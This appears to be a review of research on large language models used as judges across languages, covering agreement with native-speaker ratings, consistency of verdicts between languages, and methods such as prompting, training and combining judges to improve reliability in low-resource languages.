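*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts per language, half of them about local culture. One Kannada prompt was about why film actors don't rise to prominence in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states. Three people and GPT-4 compared the models' replies in pairs and graded them one at a time. GPT-4 agreed with people fairly well on the pairs but less well on the individual grades, especially in Bengali and Odia. One likely reason is that a judge that grades both replies too high can still pick the better one.

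GPT-4 again gave higher grades than people did. It also ranked its own replies near the top, while people put them closer to the middle.

### Results from WMT25

The WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task tested newer judges on open-ended writing. Kocmi and colleagues had people rate the replies of 16 models to the same 46 questions in ten languages. The raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 on the three criteria in the table, which shows six of the 16 models.

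| Model | Naturalness | Following instructions | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.94 | 6.24 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.73 | 6.02 | 5.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.57 | 6.10 | 5.95 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 5.10 | 5.73 | 5.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 4.49 | 4.43 |

All 16 models scored lowest on naturalness, and their naturalness scores varied the most. Llama 4 Maverick ranked fourth on naturalness but ninth overall.

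Thirteen model judges then graded the same replies, using the human raters' instructions. Twelve of them also graded summaries of product and restaurant reviews. People had already rated 17 models on this task for naturalness, coherence, faithfulness to the reviews and coverage of their content. In the next table, "Pairs of models" is the share of pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as people did.

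| Judge | Writing: pairs of models | Writing: single texts | Summaries: pairs of models | Summaries: single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
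| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The 95% includes many easy pairs. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, and 75 of these involve at least one of the six weakest models. The other 45 pairs compare the ten strongest models, whose average scores lie within 0.26 points of each other. A judge that ordered all 75 correctly and guessed on the other 45 would get about 81% of the pairs right. The best judges did better, so they must also have ordered most of the close pairs as people did.

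The figures for single texts are the share of reply pairs a judge got right, not correlations. Kocmi and colleagues compared every pair of replies to each question in each language. A judge got a pair right if it preferred the same reply as people did, or if it and people both scored the replies equally. Because there are three possible outcomes, guessing doesn't give 50%, and a judge that gave every reply a 7 would be right about every human tie. Mistral 7B was barely better than chance at ordering models but still got 0.45 on single texts, so the best judges' 0.57 is a modest improvement on a very poor judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with people less on naturalness (0.54) than on coherence or following instructions (both 0.59).

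GPT-4.1 graded the summaries far too generously. On every criterion, it gave perfect scores to almost all the outputs of four to nine models, yet it still put 91% of the pairs of models in the right order. This is possible because a few lower scores are enough to separate two averages. If a judge gives perfect scores to 95% of one model's summaries and 90% of another's, it can rank the models correctly without distinguishing between most of the summaries. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' rankings may partly reflect incidental properties of the texts rather than the criteria in the instructions.

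### What averaging can and can't correct

A simple model explains how a judge can be good at ranking models and poor at rating single texts. Suppose that for each text:

judge's score = people's score + b + e

Here b is an error that the judge makes on every text in a language, and e is a random error that differs from text to text and averages zero. If e has a standard deviation of σ, averaging over n texts reduces that standard deviation to σ/√n but leaves b unchanged.

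Suppose one model's replies are 0.2 points better than another's on the seven-point scale, and σ is 1 point. The random error in the difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of √(2/n) points.

| Replies per model | Random error in the difference | Chance that the better model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 56% |
| 46 (one language) | 0.21 | 83% |
| 460 (ten languages) | 0.07 | 99.9% |

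The numbers are invented, but they show how a judge that is nearly useless on one reply can produce a good ranking from several hundred replies.

Suppose the judge scores every Bengali reply one point too high. The ranking of the models in Bengali doesn't change, so even perfect agreement on that ranking wouldn't reveal the error. The 95% agreement at WMT25 therefore supports using a strong judge to choose between models, but not using its scores to compare a model's Bengali with its German.

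A judge's errors can also depend on how a model writes. For example, a judge may score English-like phrasing too highly and so overrate a model that tends to write that way. Judging more replies would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain. When a tester pools results from ten languages, a wrong ranking in one language may hardly affect the overall ranking.

### Two conflicting results from 2026

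*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that its model judges agreed with people about as well in low-resource languages as in others. The benchmark includes round-trip translation, from English into another language and back. Three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) rated how much of the meaning survived on a scale of 1 to 5. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the same results, 100 from each of three groups of languages. The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' at 0.80 for well-resourced languages such as German, 0.77 for the middle group, and 0.78 for low-resource languages such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha.

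In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) found much weaker agreement in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. They trained six models further on Bashkir text and had them write in the language. Three model judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters graded 126 of the texts from 1 to 5, and three native speakers graded a random 100 of these. The table shows the average scores for language correctness.

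| Model that wrote the texts | Judges | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The model judges gave their highest score to the small and very old GPT-2 base, while the native speakers put it second to last. The judges scored GPT-2 base 0.10 points above YandexGPT, a lead that could be chance, since Arabov and Khaybullina didn't test it for significance. The speakers rated YandexGPT about 1.5 points higher than GPT-2 base. That difference is much too large to be chance, even though they rated only 11 of YandexGPT's texts, so at the least the judges missed a large difference in quality.

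The same judges did better on other criteria. The next table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between their scores and the native speakers' scores, first for single texts and then for the six models' averages.

| Criterion | Single texts | Ranking of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Language correctness | 0.16 | 0.23 |

For grammar and coherence, the judges agreed only weakly with the speakers on single texts, but their average scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as the speakers' did, as at WMT25. Averaging hardly helped for language correctness, which suggests that the judges' errors there were not just random. Even on grammar, the judges understated the differences between models. They put YandexGPT 0.76 points ahead of GPT-2 medium, while the speakers put it 1.78 points ahead.

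The most important difference between the two studies is the task. In *M-GATE*, the judges and the linguists compared one English sentence with another and saw no Tigrinya. The linguists were native speakers of English. Burkert and colleagues chose this design so that the judge wouldn't need to know the other language, and they say it explains the steady agreement. Their result shows that this kind of test can work in many languages, but not that a model can grade Tigrinya prose.

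Judge size probably matters too. At WMT25, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ordered only 55% to 70% of model pairs correctly on open-ended writing, in languages that mostly have far more data than Bashkir. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) found that larger judges agreed better with people in almost every model family and language, though judges still had limitations in low-resource languages. A larger judge might therefore have done better in Bashkir, but size can't explain why the same small judges could rank the models on grammar and not on language correctness.

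The choice of languages explains little, because Dzongkha is also very scarce online and the *M-GATE* judges didn't have to read it. Averaging several raters also explains little, since both studies compared the average of three judges with the average of three people.

The choice of texts may explain part of the gap. Burkert and colleagues took equal numbers of translations from four score ranges, although most round-trip translations in normal use score near the top. Such a wide range of quality usually makes a high correlation easier to reach, because even a rough judge can tell a ruined sentence from an intact one. Burkert and colleagues, however, call this a more stringent test.

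The difference between the judges' and linguists' scores in *M-GATE* also varied slightly by language group. The judges scored 0.29 points lower than the linguists for well-resourced languages and 0.35 points lower for the middle group, but no lower on average for low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues point out that an offset shared by all models doesn't affect their ranking. It does affect comparisons between languages, though. The gap between German and Tigrinya was about 0.3 points smaller in the judges' scores than in the linguists'.

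### When native speakers disagree

A judge can't agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other. If r is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Even a judge that scored every text at its true quality would be expected to correlate with the raters' average at only √R, because the rest of the variation in that average is the raters' random error. For the linguists in *M-GATE*, r was 0.71. With three raters, R is 2.13/2.42, or 0.88, so the highest correlation to expect is 0.94.

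| Ratings | Agreement between raters | Approximate ceiling | Judges' agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M-GATE*, English sentences | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Bashkir, grammar | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Bashkir, coherence | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Bashkir, language correctness | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The Bashkir ceilings are rougher because Arabov and Khaybullina measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, rather than a correlation. The conclusion doesn't depend on the ceilings' exact values, because the native speakers agreed with each other about which texts were correct Bashkir, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor result.

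In other cases, the raters agree so little that even a perfect judge would correlate weakly with them. The correlation between the Maasai raters at WMT25 was 0.17, so the expected correlation between a perfect judge and any one of them is at most √0.17, or about 0.41. A tester who got 0.35 in such a language might conclude that the judge was poor when the low correlation was due to inconsistent ratings.

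Some comparisons with human agreement also make judges look better than they are. In a study by Burkert and colleagues, a single judge and a single linguist had a correlation of about 0.65, slightly below the 0.71 between two linguists. The paper describes the judges' agreement as at least as high as the linguists', but it uses a figure of 0.78 for the judges. That is the correlation between two averages of three raters, and averaging removes some of the random error.

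Some disagreement between a judge and native speakers is not error, because speakers from different regions may differ about which phrase is natural. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* notes that ratings can depend on whether a rater knows the dialect of the text. Watts and colleagues took the majority vote of three people for each reply. When all three disagreed, they recorded a tie for comparisons between two replies and the average for grades. A judge may then lose marks for agreeing with one group of speakers. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report who the raters were and how well they knew the language.

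### Newer models and grammatical errors

The judges at WMT25 were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may know more languages well. *M-GATE* provides some indirect evidence of this. Across models released between May 2024 and June 2026, the average round-trip score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages but only from 0.82 to 0.85 in well-resourced ones. A model that translates Kinyarwanda better is probably also better at reading it.

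Another part of *M-GATE* tests something closer to judging. For each of 30 languages, three linguists wrote sentences intended to mislead language models. Half of the sentences contain a grammatical error. In the Finnish example "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), the last word has the wrong ending and should be *Thaimaahan*. The prompt names the language and asks whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues, and the model answers yes or no.

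The best of the 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about 68% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models were near chance, and they were more likely to accept a faulty sentence than to reject a correct one. A judge with this weakness would miss grammatical errors, which would hide differences between languages.

Judges would fail less often on ordinary prose than on this test, because linguists kept only sentences that had misled at least two of five models, and Burkert and colleagues then selected the hardest. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning had the best translation score of all the configurations tested, but it scored only 0.18 on the grammar test, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person can likewise use the right ending from habit but miss a wrong one when reading. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that the model that writes best in a language is also the best at judging it.

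More reasoning didn't always help either. It improved translation in all 27 comparisons of a model with and without reasoning, and it improved most models' grammar judgments, but Grok 4.20's accuracy on the grammar test fell from 60% to 49%. Anyone who turns on reasoning in a judge needs to check the judge again.

### How often researchers check their judges

The survey searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology papers, as it stood in November 2025. It found 650 papers that mentioned model judges in the title or abstract. Only 49 of these used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of the 49 used a model to assess outputs. The search would have missed papers that named a language without using any of those terms, so the true number is probably higher.

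Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or an answer key in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, but a judge can consistently give ratings that native speakers disagree with. The other eight didn't check the judge.

Even among the 23, the check often covered only some of the languages. Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a set of rated dialogues already existed. The survey concludes that researchers still check judges mostly in English. The results from Japanese and Bashkir show that good agreement in English is weak evidence of good agreement in other languages.

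Three of the eight papers that did not check their judges used them in low-resource languages. Duwal and colleagues relied on GPT-4o alone to grade Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages it covers. Okewunmi and colleagues used three judges from different companies for Yoruba answers, but had no human ratings to reveal any gaps the judges share. Thakur and colleagues treated a judge's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba.

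## Does a model judge give the same verdict in every language?

A consistency test checks a model judge without ratings from native speakers. The tester gives the judge the same question and answer in several languages, such as English, Swahili and Telugu. The judge should give the same verdict each time because the content is the same.

Such a test can expose a bad judge but can't show that a judge is good, because a judge that accepts every answer is also perfectly consistent. The test also depends on accurate translations, since a good judge should change its verdict if a translation error makes a correct answer wrong.

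### Correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu ran an early large test of this kind. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse) judged answers from five parallel datasets, which together cover 25 languages. The datasets contain reading questions, maths problems, translations, summaries and lines of dialogue. The judges gave each answer a yes/no verdict and, in a separate run, a grade from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, counting each language as a separate rater. A kappa of 1 would mean that the judge's verdict on each item was the same in every language.

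The paper's abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in its main results table average 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Kappa is lower for the grades partly because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5.

Verdicts in European languages usually agreed most closely with those in English. On the reading questions, the kappa between verdicts in English and those in either German or Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, depending on the judge. Agreement with English was lower for low-resource languages, and one judge's verdicts on maths answers in Telugu and English had a kappa of only 0.002.

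Fu and Liu conclude that neither larger size nor multilingual training directly makes a judge more consistent. The evidence on size is mixed. Qwen 2.5's consistency showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while the largest Aya Expanse model was more consistent than the smaller ones. The evidence on training is weak because the models differ in other ways. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for many languages, had an average kappa of 0.27 on the yes/no verdicts. Qwen 2.5 had the same average with more than twice as many parameters, so multilingual training may have made up for Aya Expanse's smaller size.

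### How kappa can be low when verdicts rarely differ

Because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain, all the answers in this test were reference answers. A good judge should accept nearly all of them. Chance alone would then produce most of the agreement between two languages, so kappa can be low even if verdicts rarely differ.

If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, the agreement expected by chance is:

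chance = p² + (1 − p)²

Rearranging the definition of kappa gives the actual agreement between two languages:

agreement = chance + kappa × (1 − chance)

GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers to the reading questions, which gives a chance agreement of 95.4%. Its kappa was 0.14, so the actual agreement was 0.954 + 0.14 × 0.046, or about 96%. The table applies the same calculation to other results.

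| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-4o's kappa for summaries was the highest in the study, but on the reading questions its verdicts changed with the language about five times as often as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa in the table, although GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on 4% of items and Llama 3.3 on 42%.

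Across all 25 combinations of judge and dataset, the implied agreement averages about 78%, so the verdict differed between two languages on roughly one answer in five. That is a serious weakness in a judge, but the kappa of 0.3 doesn't show how often it happens.

Raw agreement can also mislead, since it can greatly overstate consistency when one class dominates (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). GPT-3.5 would have reached 95% agreement on the reading questions by rejecting a few answers at random in each language, and its low kappa shows that its rejections were not far from random. An answer it rejected in one language had only about a 16% chance of being rejected in another, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o on summaries. Agreement is useful for measuring how often verdicts change, but kappa is better for checking whether the judge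 rejects the same answers in each language.

This problem affects the average more than it affects the differences between languages. When the same judge grades the same dataset, the share of English answers it accepts is fixed, so the English verdicts can't explain a much lower kappa for Telugu than for Spanish. A different acceptance rate in Telugu could explain it, but that would itself be an inconsistency.

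One advantage of testing a judge only on reference answers is that all of them should pass, so whenever its verdicts on an answer differ between languages, it has wrongly rejected at least one version unless that version contains a mistake. Such mistakes do occur in reference answers and their translations, as in the human-translated maths problems in MGSM. The other rejections mean that a model can lose marks for a correct answer because of the language it is written in.

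### Adding wrong answers

The same two researchers and a colleague later avoided the problem with kappa in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026). They took 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Since half of the answers were correct, a judge that accepted half of them would agree with itself across languages 50% of the time by chance. On such a set, GPT-3.5's 96% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.92 instead of 0.14.

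They tested GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a cheaper model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text.

| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Kappa, all languages | Accuracy in English | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 93.6% | 83.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 89.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% |

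GPT-6.1 was nearly as accurate in Swahili as in English, so a model judge can be consistent in languages with less data. The other two judges were much weaker in some of these languages, but not all. Jev gave the same verdict as in English on 77.5% of answers in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian, which the dataset also classes as low-resource.

The judges made different kinds of errors. In the seven low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while only 1.4% were wrong in English but right in the other language. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Qwen mainly rejected correct answers that it had accepted in English. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong option and Qwen rejected the right one, though both had judged the two options correctly in English. A test with only correct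 answers would have caught most of Qwen's errors but missed most of Jev's.

These results are weak evidence about grading prose. The judge saw the question with all four options and had to decide whether a given option was correct, which is close to taking a multiple-choice test itself.

### Verdicts that change while accuracy stays level

A model judge can be similarly accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) had four judges choose the better of two answers, first in English and then in Chinese or a mixture of the two languages. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 90.5% in English to 87.8% in Chinese, but 11.1% of its verdicts were different. Some changes made a right verdict wrong and others made a wrong one right, so their effects on accuracy largely cancelled out. Chinese is one of the languages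 with the most available text, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes.

Studies that report only accuracy per language can't show whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same item in each language. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 22 models judge pairs of answers to questions about images in 25 languages. GPT-5's accuracy was between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language, but it may have made its errors on different items in different languages. Many of the weaker judges did worst in Kazakh, the language in the set with the fewest resources. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, scored 62.0% in Kazakh and 70.5% in Italian.

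Laskar and colleagues had used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the items, and they repeated part of the test with two weaker translators to see how much translation mattered. With the weakest translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 58.1%. For the smallest Qwen judge, the variance between languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2. The judges' ranking stayed the same. Poor translation can therefore make a judge look inconsistent, and the risk is greatest in languages that translation systems handle badly.

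A judge may also have to compare two answers written in different languages, for instance when one model replies in English to a Swahili question. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that when the question was in English, judges mostly chose the English answer, though some almost always chose the one in the other language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* found no simple preference for English when the two answers were meant to be equal in quality.

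### Scores that shift with the language

Son and colleagues were among the first to test whether judges score the same content equally in different languages. Most of their benchmark measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers. The 12 judges and reward models (models that output a score and are often used in training) averaged 68.9% across 18 languages, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had these models score the intact and scrambled reading exercises made from Belebele, which have the same content in 122 languages.

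The Language Consistency Index is based on the gap in each language between a judge's average score for the good exercises and its average for the bad ones. Each gap is divided by the largest one, and the results are averaged. If the gaps in three languages are 4, 3 and 1 points, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.67. GPT judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6.

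The gaps were smaller in languages with less data. Prometheus 2 praised a scrambled exercise in Amharic. It also gave a good exercise a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, where it wrongly called the question "disconnected from the passage". The index can't detect when all of a language's scores rise or fall by the same amount, because the gap stays the same.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four prompted judges and four reward models score the same responses in 23 languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, the prompted judges' average score was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

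Tests that only check whether a judge prefers the better response would miss this difference in scores between languages. One reward model picked the better response 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off score to all languages, 23% of the English responses passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. For example, one response accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech. The reward model correctly ranked this response below a better one in both languages, but its score was below the cut-off in English and above it in Ukrainian. A developer who filtered harmful text with a single cut-off would let more of it through in Ukrainian.

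The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse response in each pair, so they can't tell whether judges are more generous to all answers in these languages or only to bad ones. Son and colleagues' results suggest that judges are more generous only to bad answers, since good answers lost points in languages with less data. If judges raised every score by the same amount, a tester could subtract that amount, but subtraction wouldn't restore a narrowed gap between good and bad answers.

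The researchers also class none of the 23 languages as low-resource, and they class Hindi, which got the highest scores from the prompted judges, as high-resource. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Son and colleagues describe the same dataset as machine-translated. If a machine produced the translations, some of the shifts may reflect translation quality.

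### Rankings in three related languages

Chung and Freienthal tested whether a judge ranks models in the same order when only the language changes. They had six models write customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same settings for industry, problem and length. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. Its rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across the three languages, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.70. For coherence, the paper reports a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, which would mean the rankings were almost unrelated. Chung and Freienthal conclude that a judge's assessment of coherence doesn't carry over between these languages.

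The paper's average coherence scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, don't support this.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is nearly the same in all three columns. Only the top two and the bottom two models change places, and tau calculated from these averages is between 0.83 and 0.87 for every pair of languages. The paper's appendix gives yet other values, −0.14 between Estonian and Hungarian and +0.28 between Finnish and Hungarian, with wide margins of error.

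Even the few changes in rank mean little. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are within 0.02 points of each other and almost at the maximum, so one or two dialogues could reverse their order. Command-R clearly leads Llama 3.1 8B in Estonian, but their differences in Finnish and Hungarian are small enough to be chance. The grammar rankings are easier to reproduce because the models are further apart, with averages from 1.50 to 3.17 in Estonian.

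Even a real change in the rankings wouldn't necessarily be due to the judge. The models wrote new dialogues in each language instead of translating the same ones. Llama 3.1 8B may simply write less coherent Estonian than Finnish, and a good judge should then give it a lower score in Estonian. Chung and Freienthal argue that the dialogues were comparable because their similarity scores and surface rankings were stable, but acknowledge that these measures could miss differences in coherence.

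The same uncertainty affects the grammar scores, where the ranking was stable. All six models scored lower in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian. The judge may be stricter in Estonian, or the models may make more mistakes in it. Native speakers could settle the question by rating dialogues in all three languages, but the study has human ratings only for Estonian. The three raters agreed only modestly on coherence (kappa = 0.385).

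## What makes a model judge more reliable in a language it knows poorly?

A tester who needs grades for Yoruba or Basque texts may have no model judge that works well in that language. Researchers have tried to improve weak judges by changing the prompt, training them to grade, combining several of them and giving them English text for comparison. A tester can also leave the judge as it is and use a small sample of native speakers' grades to correct its scores.

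### Changing the prompt

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected 1.07 million scores from four open judges. They tried nine prompting strategies in 27 languages, 18 of which they class as low-resource. Most of the graded texts were human-written references, which should score close to 5 out of 5.

The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the choice of strategy only 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from pairings of judge and strategy, so a strategy's effect depended mostly on which judge used it. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3 27B's average score by 0.83 points but lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. Aya's score in Yoruba fell by 2.16 points.

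Neither change is purely an effect of language. The plain English prompt used as the baseline made Gemma give unusually low scores, but Gemma's scores looked normal with the other strategies. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so a bad prompt may have caused part of Aya's drop.

Comparing the judges' scores with people's ratings is more informative. The table shows how closely each judge's scores agreed with people's (Spearman's rho) for about 12,600 machine translations involving 11 African languages.

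| Prompt | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, casting the judge as a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| English, with a note about the text's language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| In the language of the text | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| English, asking the judge to translate the text first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

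Giving the judge a professional role is a reasonable default, but instructions in the text's language worked better for Gemma and much worse for Aya. A tester therefore can't safely copy a prompt from a study that used a different judge.

**Reasoning before scoring** seems to make judges somewhat more consistent. Fu and Liu found that when GPT-4o had to justify its grades, its kappa across languages rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations. A more detailed rubric didn't help, and combining it with justifications lowered the kappa on reading questions to 0.22.

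Mehrabi and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning gave the steadiest scores across languages. They divided the standard deviation of the languages' average scores by their mean, which gave 0.036 with reasoning and 0.135 with the plain prompt. But they didn't use reasoning on translations, where scores varied most. On summaries alone, the figures were 0.021 with reasoning and 0.031 with the plain prompt.

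**Worked examples** barely changed this measure, which was 0.133 with them. The examples were one perfect text and one completely wrong one, which may not help the judge decide between a 3 and a 4.

### Training a judge

A developer can train a model to grade by showing it many texts with the right grades and explanations. Few languages have such data, so researchers translate English examples or have another model write new ones.

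In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 100,000 English examples into each of six languages and used them to train Hercule, a set of judges with 8 billion parameters. Their test set, RECON, contains answers that GPT-4o wrote to match particular grades. Hercule's agreement with those grades, measured by kappa, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. The same base model trained only on English examples averaged 0.50 and scored 0.08 in Hindi.

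Native speakers also graded 100 ordinary model answers in each of four languages. Hercule's scores correlated with their grades more closely than GPT-4o's did in Telugu (0.74 vs. 0.62), Urdu (0.78 vs. 0.67) and Bengali (0.42 vs. 0.37), but less closely in Hindi (0.53 vs. 0.61). With so few answers, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training examples directly in five languages, and concluded that such examples work better than translated ones. On the benchmark by Son and colleagues, where a judge picks the better of two answers, training on English examples alone gave 64.6% accuracy. Adding examples written in three other languages raised this to 64.8%, while adding translated examples lowered it to 62.8%. The choice of base model mattered far more, with accuracy ranging from 54.3% to 64.6%. Adding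 graded translations to the English data raised accuracy to 67.5%.

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) compared ways of training judges in English, Spanish and Basque. They translated the training examples and RECON, and measured how well the judges' scores correlated with the intended grades. Judges generally did better when the rubric stayed in English and only the task and the answer were in the other language. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained on English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained on translated rubrics.

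Training in several languages also helped. The next table shows average results in Basque for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Language of the training examples | Correlation in Basque |
|---|---|
| no training | 0.567 |
| English | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.724 |
| all three | 0.766 |

The combined set was three times as large, although it contained the same examples in each language. Adapting the model to the language first also helped. Latxa, a Basque version of Llama, reached 0.760 after training on English examples, while ordinary Llama reached 0.717 after training on Basque ones.

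These gains did not reliably carry over to FLASK, an English test set that Zubiaga and colleagues also translated. Its grades come from people instead of being chosen in advance.

| Judge, tested in Basque | RECON | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untrained | 0.460 | 0.213 |
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.735 | 0.308 |
| Latxa 70B, untrained | 0.750 | 0.424 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.831 | 0.336 |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | 0.700 | 0.606 |

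Training made the 70B Latxa model worse on FLASK, apparently because it gave the top grade more often. GPT-5.2, which had no special training as a judge, did best on FLASK. The paper gives different values elsewhere for some of these models, including 0.745 for the untrained 8B model on RECON, so training may have helped that model much less than the table suggests. The 70B model got worse on FLASK under either set of values.

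Neither test shows whether the judges recognise good Basque. The bad answers in RECON were already bad in English before translation, and FLASK's grades are for the English originals. A judge that marked down an awkward Basque translation would lose points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues address naturalness more directly with a training method meant to reduce judges' preference for translated-sounding text. Amharic was among the languages where they found this bias was strongest.

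### Combining several judges

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors.

Fu and Liu combined the verdicts of three judges, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, by majority vote. The vote was more consistent across languages than the least consistent judge in eight of ten comparisons, but it beat the most consistent judge in only two. Voting can still protect a tester who can't tell which judge is least consistent.

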